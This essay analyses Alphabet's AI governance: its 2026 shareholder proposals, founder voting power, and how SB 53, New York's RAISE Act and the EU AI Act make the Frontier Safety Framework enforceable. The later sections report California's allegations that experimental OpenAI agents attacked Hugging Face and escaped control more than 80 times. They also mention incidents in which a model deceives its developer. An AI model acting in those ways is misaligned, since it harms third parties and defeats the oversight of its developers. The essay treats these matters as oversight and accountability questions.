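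In **Proposal 13**, on AI-generated misinformation, the Canadian fund manager Vancity Investment Management wanted an outside assessor to identify what more Alphabet could do about false information. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, had two billion monthly users. Vancity cited lawsuits over AI falsehoods in the United States and Brazil. It also cited tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, in which Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time.

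The board described its methods in some detail, including filters that block harmful output, an invisible watermark for AI-generated content and tests for factual accuracy. It also cited the number of adversarial exercises in the 2026 progress report, but gave no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's. The board made a better point by naming the outside groups that already test its models, though those groups were not doing the assessment Vancity wanted.

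In **Proposal 14**, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, requested a yearly report on the risks of improperly using personal, copyrighted or confidential data in AI. It wanted Alphabet to explain how the company reduces those risks and measures its success. The group had filed the same request in 2025.

The board disclosed that Alphabet keeps an "auditable system of record" of all its AI models and applications, which tracks where their data came from and how the company uses it. Website owners can also opt out of having Google train AI on their pages. The system of record would make the requested report easier to write, which weakens the claim that the report is unnecessary. But Alphabet may have legal reasons to keep the record private while it defends itself against copyright and privacy claims.

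This was the most popular AI proposal of the year. Improper use of data leads to fines and lawsuits whose cost investors can estimate, and it worries people on both the left and the right.

### The absence of a proposal on catastrophic risk

None of the AI proposals in the table concerned the Frontier Safety Framework, Critical Capability Levels, biological weapons or loss of control. In its replies to Proposals 11 to 14, the board mentioned the AI Principles and the Secure AI Framework but not the Frontier Safety Framework.

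Some proponents wrote of existential threats or dangers to society. Arjuna Capital accused Alphabet in 2024 of developing products "without addressing the existential threats posed by the technology", but its request was about misinformation. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) warned of dangers to society and the US economy as well as to the company. Vancity wrote of an "existential threat", but meant a threat to the future of generative AI as a business.

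Proposal 12 came closest in substance to addressing the framework. The framework is one of Alphabet's policies on AI development, so a committee overseeing the implementation of those policies would have had to consider it. However, SHARE argued for the proposal almost entirely on the basis of human rights and legal costs, and did not mention the framework.

Shareholders could directly propose a yearly statement of which models had reached a CCL, who had accepted the remaining risk and whether anyone had told the board. Alphabet might try to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, or argue that Google's safety reports already provide this information. The second argument would be weak on who accepted the risk and what the board knew, because Google does not publish that information.

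### The share classes and the voting arithmetic

Alphabet has three classes of shares. These were the totals on 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote in June:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own nearly 90% of the Class B shares. Together they have 6.2% of all Alphabet shares and 52.7% of the votes. The Class C shares that employees receive as part of their pay carry no votes, so employees who protest against a contract gain no vote from those shares.

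If every other shareholder turned up and voted for a proposal that the founders opposed, it would get 47.3% and fail. Support among the other shareholders is therefore more informative than the official result. If the founders cast a fraction *f* of the votes and all of them go against a proposal that wins a share *T* overall, the support among everyone else is:

T / (1 − f)

In the formula, *f* is the founders' share of the votes cast, rather than their 52.7% share of all existing votes. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal in June 2026, including abstentions. The founders had 7.48 billion votes, so *f* was 60.5% if they used them all. The equal voting proposal won 31.10% overall, so the formula gives 31.10 / 0.395, or about 79%. Using 52.7% would give 66%, because it ignores that some outside shareholders did not vote.

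| 2026 proposal | Official result | Without the founders | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: one vote per share | 31.10% | 79% | 96% |
| 14: use of data in AI | 12.21% | 31% | 38% |
| 13: AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 23% | 29% |
| 11: customer and user data | 6.01% | 15% | 19% |
| 12: AI in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 9% | 11% |

The last column follows *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which assumes that every holder of Class B shares voted with the board. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so both columns are estimates. They leave out "broker non-votes", shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. The founders' voting power may have changed slightly since the April cut-off. Alphabet (2026) announced the pricing of an $84.75 billion equity sale on 3 June.

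The founders' votes can explain the defeat of Proposal 7. About four in five of the other votes were in favour, so the proposal would have passed easily without the founders' votes. The board defends the present structure by saying that it protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it pursue ambitious projects such as AI. The same protection could help a chief executive who wanted to delay a dangerous but profitable model. It also prevents outside shareholders from forcing a delay if the founders want to release it.

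The same votes do not explain the defeat of Proposal 12, because about nine in ten of the other votes also went against it or abstained. This is surprising given a 2026 Glass Lewis survey that SHARE cited, in which almost half of US investors wanted AI oversight in a committee's charter or a similar document. Respondents may not be typical of Alphabet's shareholders. Some shareholders may also support the idea in general but have found the board's answer good enough, or have been unwilling to oppose a company that was making them so much money.

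The founders could have passed Proposal 12, however, even if every other shareholder had opposed it, because they cast a majority of the votes. Anyone who wants Alphabet's shareholders to demand stricter AI oversight therefore has to persuade the two founders.

### What a low vote can still achieve

Even a proposal that loses badly can produce information, because the board has to give investors a reason for opposing it. SHARE says the board's reply to Proposal 12 was the first explanation of where responsibility for AI oversight lay after the 2025 reorganisation. This is the clearest result of the AI proposals, though SHARE notes that a reply to a proposal is not the same as a charter duty.

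*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits Proposal 12 with the creation of the Risk and Compliance Committee, but the dates don't support this. The committee came out of the 2025 settlement of an antitrust lawsuit, which achieved far more than any AI proposal has. In its proposal, SHARE complains about changes that Alphabet made when it set up the committee.

Repeated requests from shareholders have not achieved much so far. *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12* (Schelde, 2025) states that shareholders had been raising the risks of AI-driven advertising with Alphabet since 2021. Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks* reports that SHARE filed the proposal for a human rights assessment three years in a row. In June 2025 its supporters were still asking for the assessment, and support had fallen from 18.5% to 14.3% in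 a year.

Private talks may achieve more than the votes. Alphabet says it has made "headway" with some proponents who still kept their proposals on the ballot, and it suspects they wanted publicity. It does not say what it offered them. A few large investors could also change the results considerably. BlackRock alone held 357 million votes in April, while Proposal 12 received 461 million.

A low vote can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject for about three years if the latest vote on it was too low. The minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice and 25% if they have voted three or more times. Proposal 12 received less than 5%.

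The thresholds are much harder to reach at Alphabet than at a company with equal voting because the founders' votes are included in the count. A proposal that the founders oppose needs about 38% of the other votes to get 15% overall. Proposal 14 got about 31% of those votes. This was its second vote, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027 for falling short of 15%, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that it can return that year. If every Class A and Class B share had carried one vote, the proposal would have won about 31% overall and cleared all three thresholds.

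## Who can enforce or change each commitment

Alphabet's shareholders can ask for better oversight of AI, but they can't make Google keep a particular promise. Whether anyone else can depends on what makes the promise binding:

- **Internal discipline:** managers require staff to follow a rule and penalise those who do not.
- **Contract:** two parties agree on terms, and each can hold the other to them, in court if necessary.
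- **Law:** a government, or sometimes a private person, can enforce a duty whether or not the company agreed to it.
- **Reputation:** the company loses trust, staff or customers if people learn that it broke its word.

| Layer | What makes it binding | Who can change it, and with what notice | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Internal discipline and reputation | Google, without notice | Google decides; outsiders can criticise |
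| Frontier Safety Framework | Internal discipline and reputation, and now state law | Google, which must publish and justify a material change within 30 days | Internal action, and possibly a civil penalty |
| Secure AI Framework | Internal discipline, unless a contract includes it | Google, without notice | Internal action, or a claim under the contract |
| Prohibited Use Policy | Contract with users | Google; notice depends on each service's terms | Google warns the user, then may restrict access |
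| Launch review | Internal discipline | Google, without notice | Internal action |
| Responsible AI Progress Report | Reputation, and law if it deceives people | Google, which can stop publishing it | Criticism, or a claim of deception |
| Form 10-K and proxy statement | Law | Alphabet writes them under rules it cannot change | Regulators or investors can sue |

The Prohibited Use Policy mostly binds users. Google can restrict a user who attacks a hospital with Gemini's help, but the hospital can't use the policy to make Google act, because Google's terms of service give no rights to third parties. The hospital would have to sue under general law.

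Google does not name anyone outside the company who may enforce its AI Principles or its Frontier Safety Framework. Until recently, a breach of either therefore had consequences only if Google's managers or the public imposed them.

### The yearly review and the adherence assessment

In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind commits to reviewing it at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Google must assess whether the framework is suitable and whether the company has followed it. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and the updated text. Google does not say that these bodies must approve a change, or promise to consult anyone outside the company first.

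Google does not appear to have published an adherence assessment, though it made the same yearly commitment in September 2025 and should have completed at least one by now. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page has the editions of the framework and safety reports on models. Those reports can show that Google tested a model, but they are unlikely to reveal a late review or a skipped test. An adherence assessment should reveal such lapses, but the framework requires only that Google's own governance bodies see it.

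Google's commitment to inform governments is also cautious. If it assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aim[s]" to share relevant information with them where this will help make frontier AI safer. The information may include test results and mitigation plans. This commitment is hard to breach because it is only an aim, and Google decides whether each condition applies. If Google wrongly believed that its safeguards worked, it would not consider the risk unmitigated, so this clause would give it no reason to warn anyone.

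### How outside rules harden the promises

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, Google and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments gave Google a public reason to maintain a framework, but Google risks only its reputation if it breaks them. Google later removed the clause about pausing development from its own framework, and nobody had the power to object formally. When British parliamentarians complained that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was late, Google told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, and no official body could rule on the dispute.

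**Consumer protection.** The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements that matter to consumers. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Under such laws, Google can choose how little to promise and can change its promises, but its public statements must be true while they stand.

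California is testing how far this reaches into AI safety with a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It concerns an incident in July in which experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that such tests were strictly controlled, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet decided whether this is true. If the state wins, Google's statements about monitoring and secure testing, including those about unreleased models, will carry more legal risk.

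The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) does the most to make the framework legally binding. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which almost certainly includes Google.

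Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal duties. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI researcher, says Google does not appear to have done so. The Frontier Safety Framework therefore probably serves as Google's legal framework too, and breaching it can violate California law.

Google remains free to weaken its framework. The law requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, such as thresholds, mitigations and outside testing, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". If Google makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could therefore change a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 10 June and tell the public at the end of the month, although the state might argue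 that the old, published rule still applied.

Google's list of changes for version 3.1 mentions the new lower thresholds and the stronger security level. It doesn't mention the exemption for small releases or the extra condition that must hold before Google repeats a full assessment, unless "more detail on our risk management process" covers them. Google issued no press release for this version. Instead, Google DeepMind marked its September 2025 post as updated. If a court considered the exemption or the extra condition a material change, Google would have to show that it had published a justification.

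The law and the framework also cover different models and risks. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, counting later training, so it could cover a cheap model that Google considers too far behind its best one to count as "frontier". But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition covers help with biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and it leaves out manipulation. Google could therefore argue that the state can't enforce the company's promises about manipulation or about helping human hackers.

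SB 53 will probably have little effect on Google's Pentagon work, because it excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

**New York's RAISE Act.** New York will also require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before an amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. This makes the attorney general a second enforcer of Google's promises. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, which could further limit Google's freedom to change those promises.

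A similar Illinois law will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster article, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could be the first outside check on whether Google follows its framework.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Google would still have that duty if it deleted a promise from its Frontier Safety Framework. Google has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies write a safety framework and record any failures to follow it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported.

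### A release without the promised review

Suppose Google's testers find in February 2027 that Larch, the invented cyber model, has reached the cyber CCL. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so a senior manager releases Larch to the public on 1 March, before anyone has reviewed its safety case.

At first only some of Google's staff would know that the review had not happened. SB 53 requires Google to publish a transparency report no later than the release, with summaries of its risk assessments and the "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. In that report, Google could admit that the review had not happened, falsely claim that it had, which would be a separate violation, or describe the tests accurately and not mention the review. The last would be the hardest for outsiders to detect, since a list of steps taken does not ordinarily include the ones a company missed.

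An employee would be most likely to reveal the missing approval. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Larch's testers would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the missing approval might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The criticism is fair, though the engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

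A tester could also report the problem anonymously inside Google. The company would have to update the tester monthly and share the report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The framework provides no such way for a report to reach the directors.

| Who could act | Under which rule | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's management | The framework and staff rules | Withdraw Larch and discipline the manager |
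| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| California's attorney general | Unfair competition law | Seek penalties and a court order, for example if Google misled the public |
| New York's attorney general | RAISE Act | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation |
| European Commission | AI Act | Investigate, restrict Larch in the EU or impose a fine |
| Investors and the US securities regulator | Securities law | Sue over a misleading statement that mattered to investors |
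| Users and the public | No rule about the missed review itself | Complain, or sue under general law if Larch harms them |

California would have to prove the breach, and Google's wording would make this difficult. The manager who approved the launch might claim to be the "governance function" that the framework mentions but doesn't identify, and say that the approval was a judgment that the risk was acceptable. If Google had promised a review by a named council, the state could ask for the council's minutes to check whether the review took place.

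OpenAI has used such a defence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

California's attorney general could demand Google's records. The office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 and said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But in its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public information and redacted messages, so a subpoena may not produce the facts quickly.

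Even a clear win for California's attorney general under SB 53 would cost Google little. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Alphabet took in about every 78 seconds in 2025. It does not let the attorney general order Larch off the market. The state would need another law to do that, such as the one it is using against OpenAI. The EU's maximum fine would be far larger, about $12 billion based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

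Google might not tell any government about the missed review. SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but skipping a review would not count as one. The term covers events such as a catastrophe, a deadly loss of control or a model that deceives its developer.

### The case for flexible self-regulation, and against it

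Google's best argument for flexibility is that its own rules have become outdated. If a legislature had written Google's original schedule of compute-based tests into law in 2024, the company might still have to follow it, even if compute had become a poor guide to a model's abilities. Regulators also know much less than developers about how to test a new model.

Legal liability can also make companies promise less, because they can break a commitment to a precise safeguard but will almost never break a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Google is more exposed to this problem than Anthropic or OpenAI if it uses the same document for its legal duties and its wider ambitions.

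Google writes its own promises, decides what they mean, checks its own compliance and can change the text, all while competing with companies that might release a similar model first. When it rewrote its AI Principles, it showed that it can remove a prohibition in a day. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing while publicly describing its safeguards as robust, and concern for its reputation could not restrain it because the public did not know about the incidents.

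In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend a middle course in which companies design their safety practices and governments check the results. They see SB 53 as a first step, and want California to build its capacity to evaluate and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This division of work fits the strengths of each side, but it works only if the government can see what happened inside the company.

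The argument for flexibility is also much stronger for some commitments than for others. Google needs to be able to revise a cyber test when models become too capable for it, but it doesn't need the same freedom over whether a review takes place before release, who conducts it or whether the public learns that it happened, because better models don't make those commitments obsolete. Google could make these procedures a fixed part of the framework, publish each year how many times it failed to follow them, and still change its tests as often as the science requires.
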